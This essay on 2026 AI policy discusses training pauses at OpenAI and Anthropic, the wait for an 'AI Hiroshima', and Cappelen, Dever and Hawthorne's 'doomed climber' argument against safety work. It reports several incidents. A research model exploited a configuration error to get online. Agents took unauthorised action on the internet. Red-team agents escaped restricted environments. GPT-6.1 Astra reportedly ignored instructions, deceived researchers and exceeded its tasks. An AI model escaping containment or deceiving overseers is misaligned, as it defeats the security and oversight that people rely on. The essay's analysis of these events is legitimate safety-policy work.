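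OpenAI paused some of its AI training in August, after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* noted that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Anthropic paused some training after its agents had also taken unauthorised action on the internet, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

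OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence that a company can stop, learn something and start again. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its own restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October. The pause had option value because OpenAI used it to find out what was wrong, but 11 days was far too short to learn why the model had used the configuration error to get online.

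OpenAI also gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026). OpenAI accepted some loss by withholding one version of a product for safety reasons, but it kept the abilities it had developed, and customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra.

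Rivals mostly kept going. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, while OpenAI's training was paused, and another model on 7 October. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* pointed out that four heads of AI companies had just publicly agreed that the race should slow. OpenAI launched two other GPT-6 models during its own pause. These releases show that the pauses affected little of the business. They broke no promises, because a company can stop training new models and still sell finished ones.

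Anthropic's delay in November went further, because no incident had forced it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company would put off pre-training its next model until at least January. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to improve later models. UA.News (2026) added in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* that smaller research projects continued, that more than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work, and that Amodei was ready to extend the delay. OpenAI responded the same day by proposing limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

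Both companies admit that they lose something by slowing down. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month lead that closed models had over open ones in Epoch AI's measurement. A company with such a lead could delay by six weeks once, perhaps twice, without losing it if its competitors didn't slow down as well. Fudan University's summary of a report on pausing AI gives the same reason why one laboratory can't achieve much alone, and the report recommends a pause that several countries would begin together and could verify.

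The pauses show that companies can stop, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could withdraw AI, because each company stopped something that it alone possessed. Nobody recalled an open model. After its two-week pause, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under a licence that lets people use and alter it freely, and it could no longer withdraw the model.

### Waiting for an AI Hiroshima

Many people expect governments to act on AI only after a disaster. *Britain's place in the new world order*, an article Cooper (2026) wrote for a Chatham House magazine as Britain's foreign secretary, lists AI among the forces making the world more dangerous. She argued that the world can't wait for an "AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before agreeing on rules (The Next Web, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules*, July 2026). In a passage carried by News.ru, she pointed out that countries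 reached international agreement on nuclear energy only after Hiroshima showed what the technology could do.

The history supports her more strongly than that. Hiroshima was a very clear warning, but it still took 12 years for the International Atomic Energy Agency to open and 23 for countries to begin signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the meantime, the Baruch Plan failed and the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads. The bombing also made the weapon more attractive, and Stalin made a Soviet bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima. A disaster that showed how powerful AI could be as a weapon might likewise persuade some governments to restrict it and others to develop it faster.

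Smaller warnings can work if people take them seriously. The Hugging Face incident, in the same month as Cooper's article, killed nobody, but Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) called what the model had done the most important news of a week in which Washington and Beijing were arguing about whose models to use. The incident led OpenAI to pause training and tighten its security. People who regard AI as a normal technology can see this as ordinary progress, in which something fails, engineers repair it and work continues. Those who fear a sudden loss of control can answer that the next model escaped its restrictions two months later.

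A warning about an AI model is most useful while people can still withdraw the model. If a closed model does something alarming, its owner can switch it off, and everyone else has perhaps half a year to prepare before open models can behave the same way. If an open model does it first, nobody can withdraw the model and there is no time left to prepare. This is a good reason to test the most capable models thoroughly while they are closed, and to publish the results.

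### The doomed climber

If small failures are useful warnings, preventing them might do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, defend a startling version of this idea. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because a fall from four feet may break a bone and a fall from a hundred feet will kill her. They think that work on AI safety may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

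1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen at some point. (They suggest counting any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will probably be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

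It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Suppose that without safety measures AI would fail next year and kill 20,000 people, and that with them it would fail in ten years and kill 20 million. The measures would have led to nearly 20 million more deaths. The argument doesn't apply to washing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous every year. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether it applies to nuclear safety. They present the argument partly as a puzzle, since anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

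*Optimists* reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this for three reasons. First, every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Second, near-perfect safety requires precise control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage even when it acts at random. Third, even if AI helps with protection as much as with harm, the balance will fluctuate and harm will occasionally be ahead, with worse results the later this happens.

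These reasons make failure likely, but not certain. If the annual risk keeps falling fast enough, the failure may never happen, even though safety is never perfect. But the risk has to fall faster than the possible damage grows. If the risk halves each decade while the damage doubles, the expected harm stays the same in every decade and adds up without limit. The number of deaths can't keep doubling, though, because it can't exceed the number of people alive. Cappelen and colleagues mention that an AI might do something worse than kill everyone, such as torture people forever, but that is much more speculative.

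*Mitigators* accept that AI will fail and try to limit the harm. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to an antiviral drug against a virus we know is coming, but they doubt that mitigation could keep up with very powerful AI systems, since undoing damage is usually harder than causing it. They also worry that people who feel protected will build more powerful AI sooner. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to some measures more than others. Better hospitals and seed stores would help after almost any disaster, and AI companies seem unlikely to train larger models because of them.

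*Holists* reply that the first failure isn't all that matters, and some think that a more serious one would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. Their answer overlooks that a climber who has broken an ankle may not climb again, or may bring a rope. Cappelen and colleagues admit in a note that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would end all climbing. But nobody has to let people die in order to learn, because tests can provide the warning. OpenAI, for example, discovered how its agents could escape by asking them to try.

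Another kind of holist counts the benefits that AI brings before it fails. Cappelen and colleagues call this a gamble, because an AI that can cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. They are right that the distant effects are unpredictable, but some benefits of delay are quite certain. If a failure will kill everyone whenever it comes, postponing it by ten years gives eight billion people up to ten more years of life. The climber argument applies only while the fall is still getting worse, as they acknowledge in her case, because once she is so high that any fall would kill her, chalk can only prolong her life.

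A third holist points out that preventing a small disaster may not make later ones any larger. If a terrorist is going to attack a village, a town and a city, and the police can save only the village, they should save it, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the terrorist, but answer that AI disasters may be connected, since a small early one might lead to precautions that prevent a larger one, and an apparently safe technology attracts investment and develops faster. This is their strongest point, because it holds even if failure isn't certain, as long as safety work speeds up the growth of AI's power by more than it reduces the risk.

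Some of the measures taken in 2026 are uncomfortably like the climber's chalk. OpenAI repaired its restricted environments so that it could resume training, and Anthropic delayed its next model in order to train it more safely in January. Other measures would limit how high the climber goes, such as OpenAI's proposed ceiling on how far AI should exceed human intelligence and Amodei's 14-day wait, if he lengthens it considerably. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to such limits, and they mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their argument.
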